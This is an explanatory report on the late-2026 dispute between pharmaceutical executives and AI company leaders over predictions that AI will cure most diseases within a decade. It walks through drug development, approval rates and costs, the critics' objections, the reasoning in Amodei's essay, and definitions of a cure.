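# Will AI cure most diseases? The November 2026 dispute between drugmakers and AI companies

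## How a new medicine is found, tested and approved

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it was possible to cure most human diseases within five to ten years. In November several leaders of large drug companies, including Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca, publicly disputed such predictions. Their main argument, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, is that AI cannot bypass the long work of developing a drug, testing it in people and winning approval.

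In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine. The FDA's *Drug Approval* explains the process through an invented example, in which a small company develops lowagliflozin, a pill for type 2 diabetes. This section follows the same pill from the first idea to the pharmacy.

### From a target to a drug candidate

A project usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug should act on. Lowagliflozin's main target is SGLT2, a protein in the kidneys that carries glucose back into the blood before it can leave in the urine. If a drug blocks SGLT2, more glucose leaves the body and blood sugar falls. Researchers need good reason to think that interfering with the target will help patients. For SGLT2 they have one, because other companies already sell drugs that block it. A team with a new target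 has to rely on evidence from genetics, diseased tissue and animals, and finds out whether it was right only years later, when patients take the drug.

Chemists then search for a molecule. They can test large collections of compounds against the protein, or study its three-dimensional shape and work out what might fit. The first hits are seldom usable as medicines. They may bind too weakly, or bind to other proteins as well, or the liver may destroy them within minutes. So the chemists repeatedly make and test variants, though improving one property often worsens another. The compound that the company picks for development is called its drug candidate.

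Laboratory and animal tests must then show that the candidate is reasonably safe to try in people and that it has some effect on the disease. For lowagliflozin, the minimum includes short toxicity studies in two animal species, a test for damage to genes, checks on the heart, lungs, nervous system, liver and kidneys, and measurements of how the body absorbs the drug and gets rid of it. Longer animal studies, such as those on cancer and birth defects, can wait until human trials are under way. The FDA estimates that everything before human trials takes three to six years.

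### Testing in people

Before the first volunteer takes a dose, the company sends the FDA an application with the animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and a detailed trial plan. It must then wait 30 days while the agency looks for unreasonable risks. The FDA can order a "clinical hold" that stops the trial, but rarely does. A separate board of scientists and laypeople also checks the plan and the participants' consent form.

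Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose. According to FDA's *Step 3*, it lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients with that type of cancer. Doctors learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and what its immediate side effects are. With lowagliflozin, they could also check for extra glucose in the urine, which would suggest that the drug reaches its target but would not yet show that it helps people with diabetes.

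In phase 2, the company tests the drug in up to several hundred patients over several months to two years, looking for early evidence of an effect and for the right dose. These trials are too small to prove a benefit, but they can show that a drug does little or nothing.

Phase 3 trials are designed to prove that a drug works. They enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years. For lowagliflozin, the main measure would be HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous three months. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcomes patients care about, such as keeping their eyesight. The FDA has traditionally asked for two controlled trials because a useless drug is much less likely to pass both by chance. If it has a one-in-40 chance of looking effective in a single trial, a commonly accepted risk, its chance of passing two independent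 trials is one in 1,600.

Larger trials are also more likely to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one user in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 26 percent among 300 people who take the drug and about 95 percent among 3,000.

The company then submits all its data, from the first animal study to the last trial. FDA specialists each review their own part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, as FDA's *Step 4* explains. A standard review of a new drug takes 12 months from submission. A priority review, for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious condition, takes eight. The agency may still ask for further studies, and the company then has to decide whether the drug is worth studying further.

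### How many candidates get through

Most drug candidates never reach that review. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, has the most recent industry-wide breakdown by phase, covering 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The table applies the paper's success rates to 1,000 programmes entering phase 1, with rounded numbers.

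| Stage | Programmes entering | Share that pass | Programmes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 47.3% | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 473 | 28.0% | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 132 | 55.0% | 59 |
| FDA review | 73 | 91.8% | 6 |
| Approved | 67 | | |

The likelihood of approval is 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918, or 6.7 percent. Earlier editions of the same analysis gave 10.4 percent in 2014, then 9.6 percent, then 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020. The rate varies widely between fields. Drugs for blood disorders succeed 19.1 percent of the time, cancer drugs 4.7 percent and respiratory drugs 4.5 percent.

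In its 6.7 percent figure, Citeline counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that fails in three diseases and wins approval in a fourth adds three failures and one success. Multiplying the success rates of each phase can also bias the result, as Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. They instead divide the number of drugs the FDA approves by the number that enter phase 1, and find an average success rate of 14.3 percent for 18 leading companies from 2006 to 2022.

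The decline since 2014 is also less alarming than it looks, because it partly reflects the growing share of cancer drugs in company pipelines and is partly deliberate. More than 75 percent of programmes passed phase 1 in 2006 to 2008, but fewer than 40 percent did in 2021 to 2023. Chancellor explains that companies now often enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs of an effect, so that they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials begin.

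Candidates are still most likely to fail in phase 2, where 72 percent of those that enter go no further. But more programmes now end in phase 1 than in phase 2, since every programme has to go through phase 1, so the familiar statement that most drugs fail in phase 2 no longer holds.

This is because it is much harder to check in advance whether a target drives a disease in humans than whether a drug is dangerous. Toxicity studies in two species reveal many dangers, and phase 1 starts with low doses. But a drug can hit its target as intended and still fail to help the patient, because the target mattered less than the drug's designers thought or because the disease works differently in mice than in people.

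Animal studies can be badly misleading. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, covered 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, about a fifth of which led to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies whose outcomes could be established, only three had won approval, without caveats, for the use tested in the animals. Another 29 were approved for a different condition, so they were useful drugs, but they did not help injured people as they had helped injured rats and mice. Acute injury is a difficult field, and the ratio probably should not be applied to diabetes, where blood sugar is easy to measure and several drug targets are already proven.

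Companies also drop drugs for business reasons. Phase 3 trials are the most expensive, so a company may stop after phase 2 because a competitor is ahead or the market looks too small. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that used its software to classify the reasons behind 3,180 terminated trials from 2013 to 2023, reports that business decisions were the most common reason in both phase 2 and phase 3. That count covers only trials that sponsors ended early. Many drugs fail in trials that run to their planned end with disappointing results, so the finding does not show that business decisions are the main cause of failure overall.

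If AI improved the choice of targets enough to raise the phase 2 pass rate from 28 to 56 percent, and nothing else changed, the likelihood of approval would double from 6.7 to about 13 percent, because the pass rates of each stage are multiplied together. A tool that only found molecules faster would not change that likelihood, although companies could then afford to start more programmes.

### Time and money

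The FDA gives six to seven years for human trials, and *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), gives about seven. Schuhmacher and colleagues give a longer figure of eight to ten years from the first human test to approval, and 14 years from idea to launch. An executive of IQVIA, which runs trials for drugmakers, writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that clinical development took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before.

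Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. Individual trials fill only part of a decade. Between trials, the company analyses results, decides whether to go on and prepares the next study. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Within the trials, finding enough patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 in 2024. Reducing such delays is an obvious way to try to shorten trials.

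At the average 2025 pace, a candidate that enters phase 1 in December 2026 would reach patients around the end of 2036. So unless trials get much faster, most of the medicines that could fulfil a ten-year prediction would have to be in human testing already, or very close to it. Some drugs move much faster than average, but the prediction concerns most diseases, and companies launched only 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025.

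*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average cost of $704 million for one new drug, with published estimates ranging from $318 million to $2.8 billion. The estimates differ partly because they count different costs. IntuitionLabs' *Drug development pipeline* describes a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND of 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median direct cost of research and development was about $150 million, but it rose to $708 million once the researchers added the cost of abandoned candidates and of tying up capital for years. Schuhmacher and colleagues give a figure above the published range, $6.1 billion of research spending for each new drug.

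Failures account for about 75 percent of the cost of a new drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review. The review also reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. People in the industry call this decline Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law of ever cheaper computing. The decline happened even though chemists and biologists acquired far better tools, including computers. Anyone who expects AI to transform the industry has to explain why it will reverse the trend when those tools did not.

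### Two kinds of AI

People on both sides of the dispute use "AI" to mean two different things. One is a model trained on data about molecules and cells, such as protein sequences, chemical structures and measurements of how cells respond to a compound. It may predict the shape of a protein, estimate how tightly a compound will bind to it, or propose a new molecule. Pfizer's generative model FLOWR is an example. Researchers use these models mostly before human testing begins. The programmes discussed in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) most often used AI to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, and fewer still to choose the disease or the group of patients. There is an early sign that AI-enabled programmes at small companies do better in phase 1, though so far not in phase 2.

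The other kind is the general language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, trained mainly on text and used as a research assistant. It can read papers, search databases, write analysis code, plan experiments and draft documents, so it can help at any step from choosing a target to applying for approval. Anthropic gave an example in November 2026, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026). With Claude's help, a research team worked out the three-dimensional structure of vaults, large hollow protein particles that the team had built in bacteria-like cells. Claude helped search protein databases, design the DNA, analyse the microscope data and cut the time needed to purify the particles from about three days to 90 minutes. This saved laboratory time, well before a company would have a drug candidate to test.

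## What drug executives and AI leaders said in November 2026

The exchange began with Amodei's September remark about curing most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the remark on 23 September, along with news that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism. In 金融界's Chinese version, Amodei said such cures were possible, not that they would happen. By 10 November he was using the word "will" about cures for four particular diseases.

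### The Wall Street Journal report

In early November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that drug executives were playing down the idea of AI curing disease. A Chinese summary published on 5 November, 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), included remarks from Jeff Leiden, executive chairman and former chief executive of Vertex Pharmaceuticals; Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca; and George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron.

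Leiden was the harshest, calling Amodei's September remark "complete BS", in Shrivastav's English wording. He said that AI does not work on its own and that none of the approximately 50 AI companies Vertex had dealt with had found Vertex a usable drug.

Exactly what he was denying is less clear, because reports differ. According to 金融界, he rejected the claim that most diseases could be cured in five to ten years. According to 东方财富网, he rejected the idea that AI will one day cure 90 percent of human diseases. That version has no deadline and includes a figure that was not in Amodei's reported remark. The second denial is much broader, since someone can think five to ten years absurd and still expect AI to help cure most diseases by the end of the century. Both accounts are short summaries, and 金融界 discloses that AI generated its article, so neither is enough to establish which claim he rejected.

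Shrivastav's article of 11 November also muddles the order of events. It places Leiden's "complete BS" remark below a quotation from Amodei's video for investors, as if Leiden had been replying to the video. The remark was already in print on 5 November, five days before the video came out.

Later in the month, Leiden (2026) argued in *Here’s how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%* that drug development fails so often because companies choose the wrong target. He said chemists can usually make a drug that hits the target they are given. Vertex responded by restricting itself to diseases where genetic evidence or existing drugs had already confirmed the target. If Leiden is right, it makes sense that he was unimpressed by companies that sift through compounds, but AI would also have an obvious use in picking better targets.

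Soriot was much milder. He said that disease and biology are complicated, and that it might be a little premature to say AI will cure cancer. He spoke only about cancer. In June, *AstraZeneca CEO* (Potter, 2026) had reported his view that AI was lowering the cost of drug development and improving the success rate of clinical trials.

Yancopoulos said that AI would not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, and that it would not turn 15 years into five. He presumably meant the time from first research to an approved drug, which Leiden puts at 10 to 15 years. He was therefore denying that AI will cut that time by two thirds, which leaves room for a smaller saving.

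The coverage also noted that the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug, a point that seems to have come from the reporters. 金融界 puts it in the headline and again just after a quotation from Leiden, but does not attribute it to him. The sentence refers to drugs designed entirely by AI, which is a narrow definition. 东方财富网 reports the remarks of all three executives without mentioning approvals. The executives argued from the complexity of biology, the time development takes and, in Leiden's case, his own company's experience.

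### The roadshow video

On 10 November Anthropic began its IPO roadshow, the presentations a company makes to investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the accompanying video at length. In it, Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." He added that "if we do this right" people could create an age of miracles, and that the company that gets the risks right will have society's trust.

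This claim was stronger than the one in September because Amodei was now saying what he thinks will happen, not just what is possible. It also concerned different diseases. Medicine could cure most diseases by count, by curing thousands of rare genetic disorders, while cancer remained common. It could also defeat the four diseases Amodei named without curing most of the others. Of the four, cancer, heart disease and mental illness are each a large group of conditions with different causes.

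Anthropic's written forecast was more careful than the one in the video. In a letter to investors, first published with the company's original IPO filing, its seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". They described AI as "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The passages that Constantin quotes contain no deadline, and the list leaves out mental illness.

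### The first replies

Eric Topol replied on X the same day. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a prominent cardiologist known for his research on AI in healthcare, and as an admirer of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Topol wrote that he wished Amodei's goal would come true, but that curing all these diseases in the next ten years "is impossible". He also said he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health.

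On 11 November the journalist Meg Tirrell posted Amodei's sentence on X and asked people in biology for their opinion. Dave Ricks, chairman and chief executive of Eli Lilly, answered, "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely." His reasons were that biologists have so far mapped little of their field and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". He meant that trials in which patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or not take longer than any other part of the work, and so determine when it will be finished. He was excited about using AI in his industry but expected progress to be "steady and incremental".

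Ricks's post reached many readers through a newsletter by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026) used the headline of *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* to call Amodei's medical claims ludicrous and liken them to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after its technology turned out not to work. Ricks had not called the claims ludicrous or compared them to Holmes's.

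The newsletter also reproduces less prominent replies, some more specific. Rod Wong, a physician who calls himself an "AI bull", expected development times to get much shorter, but he listed steps that companies must still complete, including mouse experiments, manufacturing, dealings with the FDA and clinical trials. Rich Law wrote that data exist for less than 1 percent of biology, and that AI would probably deliver a few better drugs slightly faster in the next decade. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, thought a realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. Patients would benefit enormously from this, but they would not be cured.

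Marcus chose these replies to support his own case, so they show what informed critics objected to but are weak evidence of how many experts agree with them. The same caution applies to Business Insider's 11 November article, which gathered criticism from doctors and a biotech executive.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, Constantin reported on 12 November. His reply didn't mention heart disease, the remaining item on Amodei's list. He may have just shortened the list, so the omission isn't good evidence of a concession.

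### Amodei on the day of the listing

Amodei came closest to answering on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that progress against many diseases was too slow and that getting from a good idea to a treatment could take decades. He believed that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could let science and medicine make a century's progress in ten years. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026) reports the statement in Chinese.

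It does not respond to any critic by name, and as reported it does not explain how AI would get around the length of clinical trials. It is closer to the September remark than to the video, since Amodei was again talking about what AI could do. A century of progress in a decade would bring cures for the four diseases only if a hundred years of research at the ordinary pace would have cured them.

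The coverage often presents Hassabis alongside Amodei as the other optimist, but his best-known prediction dates from 2025, when he said AI might find a way to overcome all diseases in as little as ten years. Reporters quoted it again in November because it resembled what Amodei was saying.

### Narasimhan's figures

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board since April, gave the most detailed reply. 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！* (2026) dates his interview in the *Financial Times* to 23 November. He disputed the prediction there that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years.

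He thought technology companies were treating disease as an engineering problem, while doctors and drugmakers knew how little anyone understands about the body, according to 新浪财经's *诺华驳斥AI行业“五至十年内攻克癌症”的乐观预期* (2026). He said Novartis estimates that people understand roughly 5 percent of what goes on inside the body. He added that AI models can learn and predict much better in programming and language because people understand much more of those fields.

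Unlike most of the other critics, Narasimhan then made his own forecasts. Novartis already saves the most time with AI in early research, before human trials. That stage normally takes about four years, and AI can shorten it by up to two. He expected the average time to develop a drug to fall from 12 years to eight within a decade, and he hoped the share of candidates that succeed after entering human trials would rise from 8 to 12 percent (Stenlund 2026, *Novartis vd*).

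If at most two of the four years saved come from early research, at least two have to come from later stages. Even an eight-year average would be too slow for the original prediction. An eight-year project would have to start by the end of 2028 to produce a medicine by the end of 2036, and Narasimhan did not expect the average to fall to eight years until about 2036.

His forecast is also far more modest than Amodei's. Cutting development from 12 years to eight would make it one and a half times as fast, and raising the success rate from 8 to 12 percent would yield one and a half times as many medicines from the same number of candidates. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade implies a tenfold acceleration. The comparison is rough because Amodei was talking about science and medicine as a whole, but no plausible adjustment would make the two forecasts agree.

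Narasimhan said that AI companies have high hopes, the drug industry is rather sceptical, and the real effect will probably lie somewhere in between. In 赵's account, his disagreement with the AI industry is over how long it will take to fill the enormous gaps in knowledge of the human body. He said regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could convince them that a drug's behaviour in people can be predicted reliably. Until then, companies still have to test their compounds in animals and then in humans, he said.

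### Boshoff and MIT Technology Review

On 4 December, *MIT Technology Review* published an article on AI in the drug industry, contrasting Amodei's promises with the experience of Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer. Boshoff described AI as useful throughout the company and its effect as gradual. Newsroom America's summary, *Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration as Anthropic Promises Fast Cures* (2026), quotes him as saying, "This isn't solved in a day by AI." The company's goal is to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials.

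The harshest judgements in the article are the reporters' own. They called Amodei's claims doubtful on their face and said that the years of human testing make it impossible to cure humanity's ills in under a decade. They also pointed out that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company, and that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis founded, has yet to start a human trial. Boshoff's quoted remarks are about the pace of the work and do not directly address the ten-year prediction. Journalists had also supplied the argument from the industry's track record a month earlier, when they noted the missing FDA approval.

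### How the objections differ

Few of these critics think AI will not cure disease, though they are often grouped together as if they all do. Some objected to the deadline, and Soriot objected mainly to anyone making the claim so soon.

| Speaker | What the speaker disputed | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Leiden, Vertex | That AI could cure most diseases, probably within five to ten years | False |
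| Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca | That AI will cure cancer | Too early to say |
| George Yancopoulos, Regeneron | That AI will cut 15 years to five | Wrong on timing |
| Karl Lauterbach, former minister | Cures for three of the four diseases within ten years | Wrong on timing |
| Eric Topol, cardiologist | Cures for all four diseases within ten years | Right direction, wrong on timing |
| Dave Ricks, Eli Lilly | The end of all four diseases in under a decade | Right direction, wrong on timing |
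| Vas Narasimhan, Novartis | A cure for cancer within five to ten years | Right direction, wrong on timing |
| Chris Boshoff, Pfizer | That AI solves drug development quickly | Right direction, slower pace |

Yancopoulos's and Lauterbach's reported remarks concern only speed or a deadline, so they do not show what either man expects AI to achieve in 20 or 30 years. Leiden is the only one whose reported words may amount to a flat denial, and whether they do depends on which summary is accurate.

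An objection to the timing is still serious, because Amodei's prediction includes a date. If the cures arrive in 2060, it will have been wrong, however much AI contributed. But this objection has different consequences from Leiden's for anyone deciding what to do now. A government that believed Leiden might see little reason to prepare for AI in medicine, whereas one that believed Narasimhan would expect 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates and might want to make sure its regulator could handle them.

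The critics also differ in how confident they are. Ricks said "not likely", which contradicts the video's claim that rapid cures will happen but not Amodei's September remark that they are possible. Topol and Lauterbach said "impossible", so they would have to show that no advance in AI could shorten the process enough. Much of that case rests on the length of human trials, which is easier to measure than how much of biology people understand.

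## The prediction, its reasoning and what would count as a cure

The forecast that drug executives disputed in November 2026 was two years old. Its fullest version is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how good the future could be if AI development goes well. His central guess was that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Later versions are much shorter and mostly leave out the reasoning.

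### How the forecast changed

In the essay, the five to ten years start only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It can direct laboratory work through robots or people, and it runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived early, he wrote, the medical changes could come seven to twelve years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats the definition to explain which kind of AI worries him.

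In April 2025, Demis Hassabis said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a cure for all disease was perhaps within reach in the next decade or so. This goes further than Amodei's prediction about "most" diseases, though Hassabis hedged it more. He also tends to base his argument on a different kind of AI, models trained on molecular data. His usual example is AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. According to *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026), Hassabis has suggested that AI could cut the roughly ten years it takes to develop a drug to months or even weeks. He acknowledged that protein shapes are only one part of the work, and that researchers must still find out whether a compound works and is safe. A single phase 3 trial takes at least a year, so "weeks" can refer only to designing a molecule.

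On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote a long post on X about why the public dislikes AI. He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments, and he doubted that cheerful marketing would help. In the passage Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He said that "actually curing cancer" would work. He conceded that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises, and called this by far the most accurate criticism of them. Less than three months later he repeated the promise in the roadshow video.

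The post shows that Amodei knew how the line would sound, but not that he was insincere in November, since someone can believe a prediction and also know that people are tired of hearing it. An OpenAI employee replied to the post by questioning whether even success would earn trust. The employee pointed out that the drug industry constantly produces advances and is still among the least trusted industries (paraphrased in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

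Amodei's remark about curing most diseases in "five to ten years" was circulating before September, when several reports say he made it. On 28 August The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) attributed it to a recent post by Amodei. The 15 August passage that Willison reproduces has no such figure, so the figure may come from another part of that post or from a different one. Amodei made the remark in September too. 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) also dates it to 23 September. He said the goal sounds hard to reach but may still come true if AI can be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development.

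Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October and included a letter from its founders to investors. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a sentence from the letter in which the founders say that AI "will profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, but hedge about cures with the words "potentially curing". The filing uses even more cautious wording for a new enzyme system that Claude discovered, which "might have the potential" to become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

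### The argument in the essay

Amodei does not number his steps, but his reasoning comes down to six premises.

1. Powerful AI will do everything a biologist does, including choosing and directing experiments. It will not just analyse data that people have collected.
2. A few discoveries drive most progress in biology. There is perhaps one major discovery a year, and together these account for more than half of all progress. Examples are CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.
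3. Talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does, so powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.
4. Cells, animals and people will still respond at their own pace, but researchers can pursue many projects in parallel, and better methods will gradually replace slow experiments.
5. Human trials will not cancel the gain, because drugs that work very well get through them faster.
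6. At its ordinary pace, medicine would defeat most diseases within the next 50 to 100 years.

If all six hold, most diseases fall within five to ten years of powerful AI.

Amodei supports the third premise with evidence from the history of biology. The same few researchers often make several of the great discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began as cheap side projects.

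This evidence is suggestive but one-sided, because it comes only from ideas that worked. Nobody keeps a comparable list of brilliant ideas that failed because the biology turned out differently, and we would need one to judge how far talent alone can go. Researchers who make one great discovery also tend to get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next.

The second and third premises do not quite imply a tenfold acceleration either. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and AI makes them ten times as fast, while the other half continues as before, progress as a whole becomes 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is just inside Amodei's range. Reaching a century of progress in a decade would require almost everything else to speed up as well. Amodei expects that to happen because he thinks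 the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

Treatments do follow from discoveries, but often slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and the FDA approved the first CRISPR medicine in December 2023. A cleverer scientist might have removed much of the 25-year wait before the 2012 insight. But the 11 years after it went largely into development and testing, and they are longer than the whole forecast period, which is why the fourth and fifth premises matter so much. Amodei concedes part of the problem when he rejects the idea of a century of progress in a single year. He reasons that experiments take time and that scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

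Claude's enzyme discovery is an early test of the third premise. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers set around 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and the AI found the system mostly on its own. Nobody yet knows what the system does. CRISPR was at a similar stage in the 1980s, when biologists had noticed something odd in bacterial DNA but had no use for it. If AI soon works out what the enzymes do and turns them into a tool, Amodei will have good evidence that intelligence was what had been missing. Finding the enzymes is weaker evidence, because computers were always likely to be good at searching very large databases.

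The sixth premise gets the least attention, though Amodei states it for particular diseases. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, he writes, so medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and by 87 percent in 100. He also suggests that reductions of 95 percent or more are possible, but those would take about 148 years at the same pace. Even if AI delivered a century of progress in ten years, the trend he cites would leave the cancer death rate at about an eighth of its current level. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which AI-run laboratories will not speed up. He could reply that progress would accelerate even without AI as new methods spread, but then his forecast would rest on that expectation rather than on the trend.

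### What the roadshow sentence left out

In the roadshow video, all four diseases would become relics, but Amodei's essay set a separate aim for each.

| Disease | Essay, October 2024 | Founders' letter, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Eliminate most of it; some rare, difficult cancers may persist | Potentially cure |
| Alzheimer's | Prevent it; existing damage may be very hard to reverse | Potentially cure |
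| Heart disease | Improve treatment | Potentially cure |
| Mental illness | Probably cure most of it; "structural" conditions may be harder | Not on the list |

The prediction for heart disease changed most. In his 2024 essay, Amodei put heart disease in a catch-all entry with diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease and other ailments, and promised only better treatment. He thought most of these would be easier than cancer, since deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half. But even with better treatment, millions of people could still have heart disease. The essay's prediction for Alzheimer's would greatly help people who are now healthy but do little for those who already have dementia.

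The video also dropped the essay's starting condition, the arrival of powerful AI. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 runs to late 2036, the same year as the latest date in the essay's aggressive scenario. But the video treated the early arrival of powerful AI as settled, while the essay presented it as only one possibility. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, the essay's period runs from 2034 to 2039, so the results could come three years after the video's deadline without contradicting what Amodei wrote in 2024.

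It is unclear whether the predicted period has begun. Two weeks before the video, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described research partnerships with six organisations. It also said that the company would need to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine, which suggests that present models are not yet enough. On 19 November Amodei again spoke of what "sufficiently powerful" AI could do, so his prediction still seems to depend on that condition.

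He also left out the warnings. In the essay he called his list of medical advances unsystematic and almost certainly wrong in its details. Reducing a long essay to one spoken sentence inevitably loses something, and he kept the words "I think". But investors who heard only the video could not have known that he once expected some cancers to remain and some brain damage to be permanent.

The essay had already described diseases as relics. Amodei hoped that today's children would one day hear of any disease the way people now hear of scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague. Those examples show that a disease can become a relic without a cure, or persist despite one. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, although doctors never had a good cure for it. Scurvy became rare because people learned to eat food containing vitamin C. Plague still infects people every year, even though antibiotics cure most of them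 if treatment starts early.

### What counts as a cure

In this dispute, a cure means the lasting removal of a disease without continuing treatment. A disease is in remission when its signs have shrunk or vanished but it may return. It is under control when it stays in check for as long as the patient continues treatment. Prevention stops people from getting the disease. Eradication means that no cases remain anywhere and nobody needs to take precautions. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated.

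Hepatitis C treatment is the clearest modern example of a cure. Tablets taken for eight to twelve weeks clear the virus in more than 95 percent of patients, and doctors count a patient as cured if a blood test finds no virus twelve weeks after the last dose. Yet more than a decade after these drugs arrived, the World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people still have the infection and that a million more catch it every year. Many infected people do not know they have it, and a cured patient can catch it again. If AI produced an equally good cure for another disease in 2030, that disease could still be common in 2036.

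HIV, by contrast, can be controlled but is rarely cured. Daily pills can reduce the virus to undetectable levels and give patients a nearly normal lifespan, but it hides in their cells and usually returns within weeks if they stop treatment. Doctors have cured only a handful of people, through risky transplants meant to treat their blood cancers. For most patients, the difference between control and a cure is having to take a daily pill and get check-ups for life.

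Cystic fibrosis shows how valuable control can be. A faulty protein causes the disease and leaves thick mucus in the lungs. Vertex sells pills that make the protein work better in most patients, who then breathe more easily and can expect to live much longer. They have to keep taking the pills, so Vertex's greatest success is not a cure by the strict definition. Leiden ran the company when the FDA approved the most important of these drugs in 2019.

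Vertex also sells a treatment much closer to a cure, the gene therapy Casgevy, which was the first CRISPR medicine. Doctors remove a sickle cell patient's blood stem cells, edit them, destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Many doctors call this a functional cure. Patients need no further doses, although they can still pass the sickle cell gene to their children, and nobody can yet know whether the effect lasts for life. The treatment is so expensive and demanding that most people with sickle cell disease, who live in poorer countries, have no prospect of getting it.

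The vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, prevents cancer but does not cure it. In England, cervical cancer was 87 percent rarer among women whose schools had offered the vaccine at age 12 or 13. If medicine did the same for every cancer, most people would say it had beaten cancer, but patients who already had tumours would be no better off. Prevention can also take many years to prove. The FDA approved the vaccine in 2006 because it prevented precancerous growths, a surrogate endpoint, but clear evidence that it prevented the cancer itself came around 2020.

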